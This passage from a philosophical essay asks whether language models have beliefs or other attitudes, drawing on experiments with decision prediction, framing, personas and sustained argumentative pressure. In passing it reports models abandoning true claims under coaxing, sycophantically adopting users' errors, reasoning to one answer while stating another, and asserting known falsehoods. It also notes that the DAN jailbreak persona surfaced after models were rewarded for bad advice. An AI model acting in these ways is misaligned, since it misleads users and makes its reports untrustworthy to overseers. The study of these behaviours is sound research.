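| 0.8 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 69% | 92% |
| 0.95 | 83% | 99% |

Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula separately to nine language models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. Then, for cases they had set aside, they estimated z from a model's answers about likelihood and used it to predict all 13 decisions. They also estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about likelihood.

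For highly capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would get 50%, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Predictions for the weaker models were much worse. As capability increased, decisions also came closer to a sharp switch at a fixed level of belief, as in the right-hand column of the table. For the best models, the one probability that the model stated outright gave over 90% of the predictive performance, so z was hardly needed as a separate estimate. A small qualification is that Smolin and Wilder kept only cases in which they could read all 16 answers. This removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, some of which may have been among its least coherent.

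These results support interpretationism about capable models, at least for problems of this type. They also suggest that such models, unlike Juliet, do not state one view about a patient and act on another. If they did, their answers about likelihood would not have predicted their decisions.

### Does the wording matter?

A rational agent's decision should not depend on which of two equivalent descriptions it reads. Smolin and Wilder compared the switching points of three models under their three wordings. The weaker models switched at different points for different wordings, and often had to be surer before acting when the choice was a bet. These differences had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra. Smolin and Wilder point out that demanding more certainty before a bet need not be irrational, since it could be ordinary risk aversion.

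The main formula can accommodate such effects because every prompt has its own a and b. Smolin and Wilder therefore ran a harder test in which all the wordings shared the same a and b. They fitted these two numbers on two of the wordings and predicted decisions under the third. They also fitted them on two of the problems and predicted decisions on the remaining one. For the most capable models, a single z still explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation.

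Other experiments have found much larger effects of wording. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) gave older models a choice that included a safe option and was worded in terms of either gains or losses. With no further information, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option every time under the gain wording and 38% of the time under the loss wording. With four cards of information, its gap shrank from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's grew from 60 points to 66. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models a voting problem that set individual interest against group interest. They chose a particular option 4.3% of the time under one wording and 68.8% of the time under a logically equivalent one.

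It would be hard to predict those models' behaviour from one stable set of beliefs and desires, but this isn't evidence for another kind of attitude. A model may misread one of the wordings, or may just continue each text the way similar texts usually go. The interpretationist can accept this and conclude that these models have less of a mind than the ones that pass.

### What a second number could have shown

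Smolin and Wilder also allowed each case two hidden numbers instead of one. The first still had to match the model's stated probability, but the second could shift any decision in either direction. They predicted each answer from the other fifteen, for all nine models on all three problems, and the predictions were nearly identical to those from one number. Letting the decisions depend on z through a more flexible curve didn't improve the predictions either.

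This counts against an extra attitude because such an attitude could lead a model to treat two patients differently even when it gives both the same 10% chance of kidney disease. It might screen the first only when the threshold is 10% or lower, as its stated belief would suggest, but screen the second whatever the threshold and take every bet that he is sick. It would then be treating the second patient's illness as settled for practical purposes, as Bratman's builder does with the highest possible bills. One number per patient could not account for these decisions, because the stated probability is the same for both. A second number could, if it were high for the second patient and low for the first. In the real data, a second number added no detectable predictive power, so there is no sign that the models had any such attitude toward particular patients, players or experiments.

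However, the test could detect only an influence that varied from case to case, because a constant one would be absorbed into a and b. For example, several of the Werewolf prompts ask the model to imagine that this is the last vote of the game, when the transcript may come from the first day. A model that does so is acting on a supposition or a pretence, because it has good reason to disbelieve what it imagines. But it supposes the same thing about every game, so no second number would reveal the supposition.

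The same goes for hinge commitments. A model that takes for granted that words in a patient's profile have their usual meanings does so for all 500 patients. To find out whether this was a hinge commitment, an experimenter would have to challenge it, and none of the 16 questions did.

If the word "bet" triggered an alief, such as an automatic reluctance, the switching point would be higher for bets. Smolin and Wilder saw this in weaker models, though risk aversion would look the same. An association that affected only some cases could have needed a second number. The patient profiles state each person's race, so a strong racial association that changed the decisions but not the stated probabilities might have been detectable. But the prompts told the models to reason before answering, which favors considered views over automatic reactions, just as the visitor on the walkway would say yes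 if asked whether to recommend it to a friend.

A second number would not have proved that there was a new attitude either. Suppose an experimenter told the models to treat half of the patients, picked by coin toss, as sick when planning hospital beds. The bed plans would depend on the coin toss and the stated probabilities would not, so a second number would improve the predictions. A defender of acceptance could say that this number stands for acceptance, but it could equally stand for a second belief, about which patients the experimenter wants the model to plan for. This makes the second step of the parsimony argument hard to fail, which is a reason to be wary of relying on it too much.

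### Who has the belief?

So far, "the model" has meant whatever produced the answers. That could be the trained model, whose weights are the same in every conversation, the model as it runs in one conversation, or a character it plays in that conversation.

Smolin and Wilder looked at the first two. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five separate times without committing to a number, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case. They also asked each model all 16 questions after each of 20 different pieces of reasoning. A model's answers after one piece of reasoning helped predict its answers after another, but answers that followed the same reasoning were usually better predictors, and sometimes much better.

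The trained model therefore has general tendencies, and each conversation develops its own view. Unlike a doctor who changes her mind as she thinks, the model can reach several different conclusions about a patient at once, in separate conversations. We predict its behaviour better by crediting each conversation with its own belief about the patient than by crediting the trained model with a single one, so an interpretationist has reason to do the former. Goldstein and Lederman come to a similar conclusion because the trained model's behaviour varies too much across conversations.

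Beckmann and Butlin discuss several candidates, which differ most clearly in a conversation where a chatbot begins as a helpful assistant and gradually comes to claim that it is conscious, as some chatbots do when a user keeps asking about their experience.

| Who has the attitudes | The chatbot that changes character |
|---|---|
| The model in one conversation | one mind, whose character changed |
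| The conversation, even if another model takes over | one mind, whose character changed |
| A character within one conversation | two minds, one after the other |
| A character wherever it appears | two minds, each of which may also appear in other conversations |

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours the view that we talk to the conversation, or more exactly to a virtual entity tied to its thread of memory. Beckmann and Butlin object that if the model changes partway through a conversation, the new model cannot use the old one's internal states. Claude once planned to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit" in a line that began "His hunger". Switching to a different model after those two words would erase that plan, which is something very like an intention. The new model would have only the text, and might end the line with "habit" instead.

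Jonathan Birch rejects all of these candidates on the grounds that little connects one step of a conversation to the next except the transcript. Keeling and Street (2026) classify him as an illusionist about characters, someone who thinks they are projections in the user's mind with no beliefs or desires of their own. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also stores numbers for each earlier token and uses them as it writes. In a small experiment, they took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to claim consciousness, and altered the stored numbers for its own past replies without changing the transcript. They then asked the model ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original numbers and a "language model" every time with the altered ones. This shows that the stored numbers affect the model's answers. But the same model can normally rebuild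 them from the transcript, so Birch could say that they are a consequence of the transcript and not a separate connection.

Whether we need pretence depends on which candidate has the attitudes. If they belong to the conversation, a chatbot that plays a secret service agent is saying things it does not believe, and pretence seems the natural description. If they belong to the character, the character may simply believe what it says. Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that the answer differs from case to case. When a model plays Charles Darwin, its internal representations of what is true stay largely intact, which suggests one believer playing a part. When narrow training on something like insecure code makes a model malicious in general, those representations change more broadly, which makes it more plausible that a different set of beliefs now guides its behaviour. The parsimony argument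 doesn't help us choose, because it is about limiting the kinds of attitude we posit, not the number of believers.

Smolin and Wilder's method could be extended to characters. An experimenter could have a model play an alarmist doctor, ask the usual 16 questions about each patient, and then offer a bet outside the story, with points going to the model rather than the doctor. If the doctor's number also predicted that bet, the model would have taken on the doctor's belief. If the number from ordinary conversations predicted it instead, the model would have kept its own view of the patient while speaking for the doctor.

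## The case that these systems only imitate attitudes

An actor who plays an alarmist doctor has her own beliefs about the patient. Sceptics about language models think that a model playing the same part has no beliefs, because it only produces the kind of text that someone with beliefs would write. They give several arguments for this, and some are compatible with the model having attitudes other than belief.

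### Shanahan's caution

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) imagines that Alice asks Bob, and then a simple chatbot, which country is south of Rwanda. Bob says he thinks it's Burundi, and the chatbot gives the same answer. Alice might remark that they both knew. But Bob knows that a person is asking and has some idea of what she wants to find out, and he could check his answer in a book or argue about it with her. The model inside the chatbot only computes which words are likely to come after Alice's question and the few lines of sample dialogue that its developers put before it.

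A language model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong" and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". Readers see a fact in the first completion and a line from a rhyme in the second, but the model does the same thing both times. Shanahan therefore distinguishes knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow certain words from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Fine-tuning on human ratings doesn't change his view much, because he thinks it only shifts the model toward likely words that raters would approve of, so that it calls a divisive politician "a well-known politician" instead of insulting him.

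Some readers took Shanahan to mean that a language model cannot have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. In his 2024 clarification, he says he was making a point about how to use the word "belief". When he denies that language models literally have beliefs, he means that the word is not always appropriate for a model, even where it would be appropriate for a person who said the same thing. He thinks the word belongs first of all to situations where someone goes and finds something out. A person who is asked whether a pot is full of water can look inside and change her answer, but a simple chatbot can't. The word needs fewer caveats as developers give the system images, then web pages and code, and then a real or virtual body.

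This caution applies more to the chatbots of 2022 than to a language agent that reads an oven's thermometer and corrects its recipe. It still applies to such an agent to some extent, because having a camera doesn't guarantee that a system's words depend on the things they describe. In another of Shanahan's examples, a system might report a dog in a picture because it has detected a kennel. An experimenter could test for this by removing the kennel and seeing whether the report changed.

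### A standard that may not apply

The philosopher Camila Hernandez Flowerman argues for the stronger conclusion that, on some common views of belief, a language model cannot have beliefs. She sorts views of belief by whether they hold that belief is subject to a norm, such as that people ought to believe only what is true. Some philosophers deny that there is any such norm. Others accept one only in a trivial or conceptual sense, much as moving diagonally is part of being a bishop in chess. Normativists think the norm is more substantial, so that people with a false belief have a belief they ought not to have. Hernandez Flowerman argues that if there is a norm in either sense, the structure of language models prevents them from having beliefs or intentions.

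Hofweber and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about purely pre-trained models, but thought fine-tuning could make truth the standard for a model's states. An argument from structure is harder to answer this way, because fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights but not its architecture.

One reply is that there is no such norm. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, accepts that people ought to believe some things, but thinks the reasons are always general ones, such as moral or personal value. A baker ought to have correct beliefs about allergens because a guest could die, and we don't need a special norm of belief to explain this. Schnurr (2017), in a doctoral thesis on normativism, objects to making any kind of norm a necessary condition of belief.

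Even if belief has a norm, we need to know what makes a creature subject to it. A dog that barks up a tree after the squirrel has left is mistaken, although it knows nothing about norms. If the norm applies wherever a state's function is to be true, training might give a model's states that function. If it applies only to those who can recognise it and try to follow it, dogs have no beliefs either. The argument needs a requirement that dogs meet and models don't. The ability to go and look, which Shanahan describes, is a good candidate, but some language agents can do something similar.

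### Likely text and true text

A third argument is based on how models generate text. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) describes text generation as a random walk on a graph. The points on the graph are tokens, and the text so far determines the probability of moving to each possible next token. The system draws one at random according to these probabilities, then repeats the process.

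Suppose that after "Bake the cake at", a model gives 350°F a probability of 0.8 and 450°F a probability of 0.2. A developer can move these probabilities further apart or closer together with a setting called temperature, T, which raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If T is 0.5, the probability of 350°F becomes 0.8²/(0.8² + 0.2²), or about 0.94. If T is 2, it becomes √0.8/(√0.8 + √0.2), or about 0.67. Changing T therefore changes how often the model gives the right figure, 350°F, even though the model has received no new evidence about cakes and the procedure treats true and false figures alike.

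Quattrociocchi and colleagues therefore write that "mode persistence is not belief". If a chatbot answers 350°F every time, that shows only that it puts most of the probability on that answer. They think larger models estimate the probabilities better but still don't track truth. They also think search tools and memory make the answers look more reliable without giving the system what normally makes a person reliable.

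They are right that a consistent answer isn't enough for belief. But the temperature setting affects only how the system draws from the model's probabilities. Those probabilities stay at 0.8 and 0.2, and they are a better candidate for a degree of belief. The graph also doesn't show how the model arrives at them. A chess program's game is a path through board positions whether the program looks ahead or picks its moves from a list. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict likely moves, yet experimenters found a representation of the board inside it and showed that it used it.

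Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether language models also represent what is true. Early probes for truth had mixed results. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, have since used probes with added controls to investigate belief-like representations. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that we are sometimes justified in crediting language models with beliefs and desires, provided we understand these in undemanding terms. It does not extend this claim to conscious experience or require a model's beliefs to be equivalent to a person's.

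### A player with one desire

In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) deliberately takes an approach that favours chatbots, and still concludes that they do only one thing for a reason. Following Dennett, he credits a system with whatever beliefs and desires make its behaviour predictable. In an informal test, ChatGPT 3.5 told him that the novelist Honoré de Balzac had married in Berdychiv, Ukraine, and was not in Rome on his wedding day. It also recommended Berdychiv to an imaginary fan who wanted to visit the town where Balzac was married. Frankish thinks we could have predicted these answers only by supposing that ChatGPT believed Balzac had married there. In another trial it said the wedding was in Paris, but he still thinks that chatbots have millions of beliefs.

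Frankish is much less willing to attribute desires to chatbots. On Dennett's approach, we should attribute to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs, and a chatbot has no needs that it could meet by informing or advising anyone. Frankish therefore compares it to a chess computer. We need attribute to the computer only a desire to play chess, and to the chatbot only a desire to play what he calls the chat game. In this game, the chatbot receives text from an unknown source and has to reply in a way that would be cooperative in a human conversation, which means being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Instructions can change the rules for a session, for instance by asking for fiction or verse.

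Frankish thinks the only thing chatbots do intentionally, meaning for a reason, is make moves in the chat game. In his view, a chatbot that answers "350°F" isn't asserting anything or giving advice, although it may well believe what it wrote. ChatGPT named Berdychiv because it wanted to play and believed this was a good move. It believed this partly because it believed Balzac had married there. If its instructions call for fiction, it can make a good move by writing something it disbelieves. An instruction to assume 450°F would change the rules in the same way, so the oven chatbot could write 450°F while believing that cakes bake at 350°F. We could explain this with beliefs and a single basic desire, the desire to play.

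Frankish considers the objection that such a chatbot's beliefs are really about sentences. It might believe only that the sentence "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" satisfies the rule about truthfulness, rather than that Balzac was married there. Frankish suspects that the two descriptions would predict the same answers, and on his approach there would then be no real difference between them. A representationalist would disagree, because a model might represent the sentence's usefulness in the game without representing anything about Balzac.

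Frankish also gives a reason to doubt that chatbots accept claims in Cohen's sense. A person who accepts that she should avoid monosodium glutamate, and that some crackers contain it, will conclude that she shouldn't eat those crackers and will act on that conclusion. Frankish counts such acceptances as a second kind of belief, one that depends on language. He thinks people choose which premises to adopt and how to use them according to their needs, using more basic abilities that chatbots lack. On this view, chatbots would have no acceptances, even though they would have many beliefs.

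This part of his argument is weaker for language agents. Frankish describes chatbots that only shuffle sentences, whereas an agent that sets an oven acts on its conclusions. The agent in the earlier example discovers peanuts in a cake after receiving its final score. If it warns the guest, Frankish could call the warning one more cooperative reply. But if it calls back the delivery van without writing to anyone, a desire to keep the guest safe would predict this better than a desire to play the chat game. Frankish might object that the agent has no needs, but the chess computer has none either, and he attributed a desire to it because this helped predict its moves.

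### If there are no beliefs

Even if the oven chatbot has no beliefs, some state in it still leads from the instruction to the recipe, and perhaps to an estimate of the electricity bill. If that state represents cakes as baking at 450°F, and does not have to be true to be correct, it resembles a supposition. Doubt that models have beliefs can therefore support the view that they have other attitudes.

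If models' states have no content, models lack other action-guiding attitudes as well as beliefs. A chatbot can't suppose, want or pretend that cakes bake at 450°F if nothing in it is about cakes. It could still have a habit in the form of a stored policy, but that habit isn't an attitude because it doesn't have a proposition as its content.

| Claim | Beliefs | Other attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| "Belief" is a misleading word for simple chatbots | the word needs caveats | "desire" and "intention" probably need them too |
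| Models cannot be subject to the norm of belief | none | no intentions, but perhaps suppositions |
| Models track likely text and not truth | none | perhaps suppositions, if their states have content |
| Chatbots only play the chat game | many | one basic desire and no acceptances |
| Models' states have no content | none | none |

Quattrociocchi and colleagues would probably reject suppositions as well, because they also deny that language models operate on representations of the world.

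Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models' outputs are meaningless, which comes close to denying content altogether. They consider two ways the outputs might have meaning without the model having intentions. The first is deference. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" to mean elms, because she relies on people who can tell them apart, and a model might rely on the people who wrote its training text. The second is that a word's meaning might consist in its relations to other words and concepts. They reject both, though they accept that people can gain knowledge from what a model writes.

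New names are a problem for the idea that a model only passes on other people's meanings, as a library does. Lederman and Mahowald point out that models sometimes use new names for new things. For example, a chatbot might invent a recipe, call it "Marlow sponge" and keep using the name. No earlier writer could have given the name that meaning. If the chatbot had beliefs, desires and intentions, we could explain how the name refers to the recipe. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the name means nothing until a reader adopts it. But meaningless outputs would not show that a model's internal states have no content. Othello-GPT, which never uses words, has an internal board that seems to represent the positions of the pieces.

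### Turning imitation into a hypothesis

Calling a chatbot's behaviour imitation predicts nothing until someone says how the imitation works. Schulz and Scheuber do this with what they call the extrapolation explanation, on which a model's response is whatever its training text predicts for that input. They are interested in psychiatric states such as anxiety, and they set three criteria for claiming that a machine's state corresponds to a process in people:

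- **Cause.** The machine's history must have changed it, as shown by comparison with an identical copy that lacks that history. A study should also report whether the change affects what the machine can do or what it tends to do, and whether it lasts into a new conversation.
- **Alternatives.** Nothing except a process shared with people should explain the change. Extrapolation is one alternative, and others include general damage to the model and a questionnaire that doesn't work on machines.
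- **Correspondence.** The results must fit one theory of the human process and not its rivals.

Research on learned helplessness shows why the third criterion is needed. Seligman and Maier found that dogs exposed to uncontrollable shocks later put up with shocks they could have stopped. The dogs may have learned that nothing they did mattered, or passivity may be the default response to long shocks, which animals learn to suppress when they can end the shocks. For decades, both theories predicted the results equally well. Then Amat and colleagues silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats ended shocks by turning a wheel. A day later, these rats were as passive in a new task as rats that had never had control, which only the default theory predicted.

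The oven chatbot easily passes the comparison with an identical copy. A copy without the instruction writes 350°F, so the instruction caused the change, and the change disappears in a new conversation. To meet the correspondence criterion, an experimenter would have to find a case where acceptance and pretence predict different results, such as connecting the chatbot to a real oven. Extrapolation is harder to rule out, because a great deal of text describes what people do when told to assume something.

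Schulz and Scheuber applied the criteria to 43 studies that used psychiatric terms for a machine or induced a comparable state in one. Eleven met the cause criterion in full and 25 in part. In 13 studies, the data supported an alternative explanation, and in 12 of those a description, an instruction or a change in the input's content was enough to reproduce at least part of the effect. For example, in a study of chatbots that gambled on a losing slot machine, half of the prompts mentioned that the machine might have hidden patterns, and the chatbots' reasoning showed the most signs of an illusion of control with those prompts. Only three studies tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, and none was conclusive.

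Extrapolation could not explain the changes in nine studies, because the machines had never learned from text or because every condition used the same input. Another 27 did not test that explanation, though the states they induced may still be real, and seven induced no state. Two language models classified the studies and agreed on 41 of the 43, but no human coder checked their work. The audit covered psychiatric states, not suppositions or intentions. Studies of those attitudes face the same problem, however, because people have written at least as much about how someone with a plan or an assumption behaves as about how an anxious person does.

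### Asking another model to predict the result

Schulz and Scheuber test for extrapolation by asking other models to forecast an experiment's result. At least two of these models come from developers other than the studied model's own, because a copy of the studied model would share its weights as well as its training text. Schulz and Scheuber give each forecaster the text meant to induce the state and describe what the experimenters will measure. The forecaster then predicts, under several wordings, the result for a person who has read the text and for a model that has read it.

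Schulz and Scheuber asked three models about the study in which GPT-4's anxiety score rose after a traumatic story and fell after a relaxation exercise. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B said they did not know the study. When asked what a person would score, all three predicted the direction and size of both changes. But when Schulz and Scheuber reran the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5's own score repeatedly fell further after the relaxation text than in any of the forecasts.

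If the forecasts are right, the experiment can't distinguish an anxious model from one that is continuing a text, because both would give the same answers. It therefore doesn't show that the model lacks anxiety. If the forecasts are wrong and the result is stable, researchers can look inside the model for a state that would explain it. They don't yet have evidence of such a state, because the forecasts may have failed for another reason, such as sensitivity to the wording of the text.

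Many possible experiments on attitudes would do badly by this standard. Suppose we showed another model the oven chatbot's instructions and the offer of points for predicting the figure in a standard cookbook. Like most human readers, it would almost certainly forecast that the chatbot would write 450°F in its recipe and predict 350°F for the cookbook. The offer might still help to distinguish acceptance from belief, but it couldn't distinguish acceptance from a good imitation of it.

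An interpretationist would question whether imitating an attitude differs from having one. On this view, the chatbot has an acceptance if attributing it predicts what the chatbot does across enough situations. Schulz and Scheuber ask what produces the behaviour, so their test matters most to representationalists and to functionalists who care about internal causes.

A forecaster can't read a state that training has put into a model's weights, so they use a copy of the model that is told about the state instead, as in the proposed devaluation experiment. Even if that copy behaves differently from the trained model, the trained model may still be imitating something. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a reasoning model for giving incorrect advice, and its written reasoning then mentioned characters such as DAN more often. DAN is a persona that users invented to get chatbots to ignore their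 rules. The rewards may have strengthened a character already present in the model's training text. To test for this, researchers can remove the internal feature associated with the character and see whether the behaviour remains.

The best way to rule out extrapolation from the input is to keep the input the same and change the model's activations. An experimenter could compare a model's activations when she tells it to assume a figure and when she presents the figure as fact. She could then give two copies of the oven chatbot the same instruction to assume 450°F, and alter one copy's activations to match those from the "fact" prompts. If only that copy predicted 450°F for the cookbook, the prompt could not explain the difference. The chatbot would have an internal state that marked the figure as assumed and limited how the chatbot used it. Schulz and Scheuber warn that such experiments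 need components that researchers can tell apart, and that current models rarely have them.

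## Does resistance to argument show that a commitment is not a belief?

Researchers who cannot separate the components inside a model can still argue with it and see which claims it gives up. According to Pritchard, people keep their hinge commitments even after admitting that they have no rational basis for them. A model that keeps saying that 2 + 2 = 4 after losing every argument about it could therefore have a hinge commitment, but it could also have a strong belief, since people hold on to their strongest beliefs through a great deal of argument too.

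### What evidence does to a strong belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to apply to odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true) / (chance of the evidence if it is false).

Suppose a baker is 0.999999 sure that her oven's thermostat works, so her odds are 999,999 to 1. Then a thermometer disagrees with the thermostat, a cake burns at the usual setting, and an electrician reports a fault. If these are independent, and each is 1,000 times more likely with a broken thermostat than with a working one, her odds fall to about 1,000 to 1 after the first, even after the second, and 1 to 1,000 after the third.

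| Pieces of evidence against | Starts at 0.9 | Starts at 0.999999 | Starts at exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.999999 | 1 |
| One | 0.009 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Two | 0.000009 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Three | almost 0 | 0.001 | 1 |

After the thermometer reading, the baker is still 99.9% sure, so anyone who argued with her might think that nothing could change her mind. Someone whose probability was exactly 1 would never change her mind, because evidence multiplies the odds that she is wrong, and any multiple of 0 is 0. The two people can be told apart only by how they respond as the evidence builds up. An experimenter who can read a model's probabilities could see the difference early, because the odds of a firm but less than certain believer fall with each piece of contrary evidence, even while the answer stays the same.

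A probability of exactly 1 isn't a good model of a hinge, though. In *What hinge epistemology and Bayesian epistemology can learn from each other*, Vassend (2023) points out that most hinges can lapse, while a probability of 1 can never fall. A probability just below 1 doesn't work either. Suppose a man is 99% sure that physical objects exist, and thinks that, if they do, there is a 50% chance that his friend is walking towards him. If they don't, his friend can't be walking anywhere. By Bayes' rule, if he learns that his friend isn't coming, he should become only 98% sure that physical objects exist. But a hinge is not supposed to become more doubtful because of news like this. Vassend concludes that hinges have no probability of their own, and that people assign probabilities to other things on the assumption that the hinges hold.

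If he is right, an experimenter looking for a hinge in a language model has to examine how the model treats evidence, rather than look for a very high probability. The model's answers could not reveal a probability of exactly 1 anyway, since it gives every token at least a tiny chance.

*BASIL* (2025) asks for a model's probability before and after it reads some evidence, then compares the second figure with the one that Bayes' rule gives from the first. Models often depart from Bayes' rule. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), they were confident when the evidence was true and relevant, but irrelevant evidence made them less confident, although it should have made no difference. An odd response to evidence is therefore not enough to show that a model has a hinge commitment.

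### Twenty turns of pressure

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Anna Sokol, Marianna Ganapini and Nitesh Chawla looked for commitments that models would keep even when the models could not answer an argument against them. They chose five claims on which much else depends: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the moon landings happened, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They regard the claim about Madrid as the least central.

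They tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In February 2026 they tested eight successors, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Each group had two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

A dialogue began with a falsehood, such as that 2 + 2 = 5, which the model rejected. Over as many as 20 turns, the user then tried four kinds of challenge:

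- sceptical arguments that the model can't really know anything, because it learned from data it has no way to check;
- appeals to friendship and trust;
- attempts to turn the model's earlier concessions against it;
- criticism of the way the model argues, instead of what it argues for.

None of these gave the model any evidence about arithmetic or the shape of the Earth. Sokol and colleagues ran each dialogue five times, in fresh conversations and at temperature 0, so that the model should always output its most probable next token. A model counted as giving in if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement in at least one of the five runs. Expressing some uncertainty while still affirming the truth didn't count.

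All eight older models gave in, typically within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship and trust were enough to move each of them. Some agreed that Barcelona was the capital of Spain after the user established that friends trust each other. Several newer models rejected such appeals and pointed out the contradiction the user was leading them into, and some were willing to stall or refuse to continue. But they too eventually gave in. They first conceded an abstract point, such as that their confidence only reflects patterns in their training data, and then applied it to ordinary facts. The most resistant models held out until the user began to criticise how they argued.

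Sokol and colleagues infer that the models treated these claims as contested rather than as fixed points, because the models defended the claims while they had a reply and withdrew them when they ran out. A person who treats a claim as a fixed point can reject an argument against it without finding the flaw. Moore, for example, could have told a sceptic, "I can't answer you, but I still have two hands." None of the models that gave in responded this way.

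This is good evidence that the models weren't treating the claims as hinges in those conversations, because Pritchard's hinge commitments are supposed to survive this kind of concession. But a firm belief should have survived too. Someone who is 0.999999 sure that 2 + 2 = 4 has no reason to change her mind on hearing that she learned arithmetic from other people, or that a friend would like her to. The experiment can't distinguish hinges from firm beliefs, because a model should keep the claim in either case. A model that gives in may have held the claim only weakly, or what it said may not have expressed its belief.

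### What counts as giving in

The one-run rule makes it hard to tell how weak the commitments were. Suppose a model would give in during one conversation in ten. If the runs were independent, the chance that it gave in at least once would be 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) over five runs and 93% (1 − 0.9²⁵) over the 25 runs for all five claims. Runs at temperature 0 tend to resemble each other, so the true figures could be lower, but a model marked as giving in may still usually hold firm. The paper also describes the dialogues in one place as running for all 20 turns whatever the model replies, and in another as stopping as soon as it gives in. If they stopped, there is no way to tell whether the model would have come back to the truth a turn later.

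Sokol and colleagues also didn't compare 2 + 2 = 4 with minor beliefs. If a model gave up 2 + 2 = 4 after 15 turns but the population of a small town after two, the arithmetic claim would be more resistant to argument, even though the model gave up both in the end. They didn't test people either. They predict that people would keep the claim while conceding the argument more often than models, and that those who gave in would have more varied reasons. This seems likely for 2 + 2 = 4, but some people would announce a doubt they didn't have, like the student who said she doubted that she had hands and then picked up her bag.

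A model might likewise only be pretending to have changed its mind. The prompts included an instruction not to treat the falsehood as a mere hypothesis, and the count excluded replies in which a model openly played along, but a model can also play along without saying so. After GPT-4o accepted that the Earth is flat, it described a sun circling overhead like a lamp and stars hanging like lanterns from a dome. Sokol and colleagues note that people draw out the consequences of their beliefs in a similar way, but can also do this with something they are only supposing. The detail about lanterns sounds more like part of a story than a conclusion drawn from a belief.

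Newer models may also play along with a false claim without believing it. In its system card for Mythos 5.1 (a report on testing the model), Anthropic found that the model complied more often than recent Claude models with system prompts asking it to assert things it knew to be false, when it judged them fairly harmless. A model might well judge it harmless to call Barcelona a capital.

A model's written reasoning can help show whether it has changed its mind. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked models factual questions and then challenged their answers eight times without offering new evidence. In one case, Qwen3-32B correctly worked out where in the body a certain tissue is found. When the user asked whether it was sure, the model reasoned its way back to the same answer, option C, but then told the user that the answer was D.

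When Qwen3-32B first switched to a wrong answer, its reasoning still reached the right one about half the time (50.7% of cases on one set of questions and 50.0% on another). With its separate reasoning step turned off, these figures fell to 12.8% and 14.6%, and the model switched answers more often. A model that reasons to one answer and gives another probably hasn't changed its belief. However, written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced an answer, and Qwen3-32B is much weaker than the models companies now offer.

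In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested the obvious explanation for why a model adopts a user's mistaken opinion, which is that it is trying to please the user. They added a mistaken user opinion to multiple-choice questions and gave them to GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and to Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The models were always told that their score depended only on being right. The opinion had about the same effect whether a model was told that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. The models also followed a false claim more often when it came from an expert or a reference work than when it came from the user, and more often the more reliable the prompt said the source had been.

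We would expect that pattern from belief. Someone who is only humouring a user has no reason to agree when the user can't see the answer, but someone who takes the user's opinion as evidence still does. These were single questions with plausible wrong answers, though, so we can learn little from them about a model that says 2 + 2 = 5 after 20 turns of coaxing. An experimenter could combine the two designs by coaxing a model until it gives in, then telling it that only a private grader will see its next answer.

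### Newer tests of sceptical argument

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek have all released newer models since February 2026, but nobody appears to have rerun the 20-turn dialogues on them. Au and Noronha (2026) ran the nearest thing to an independent test in *Beyond Social Pressure*, putting 90 questions to seven other models. They challenged the models by citing philosophers to argue, for example, that nobody can confidently assert anything, that the model's reasoning has no special authority, or that it has no lasting self that could be committed to a view. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the one the model gave when unchallenged.

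Au and Noronha's results are easier to interpret because they report how often models conceded. Nemotron 3 Super 120B conceded at least something on 23.3% of the questions and Ministral 8B on 86.7%. But no model conceded completely on more than 12.2% of them, and one did so on only 1.1%. A single sceptical argument usually made the models qualify what they had said without taking it back. People who graded some of the same answers agreed only 70% of the time on whether a model had conceded anything, so the 23.3% and 86.7% figures are less certain than they look. Many of the questions were also about ethics or the model itself, where a good argument may deserve a concession.

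Four of the models then received another philosopher's argument. Mistral Small moved back towards its original position in 50.9% of comparisons and further away in 5.3%. Nemotron moved back in 11.8% and further away in 31.6%, although it had been the hardest to move at first. A longer argument therefore doesn't just increase the effect of a short one, and a model's response to single challenges is a poor guide to its response over 20 turns.

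### Central and peripheral facts

Quine would expect a model to protect its central beliefs by giving up less important ones. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and proposed an unseen planet, which turned out to be Neptune. In *Epistemology of Language Models*, Kim and Thorne (2024) used 1,709 items based on school science to test whether language models reason in the same way.

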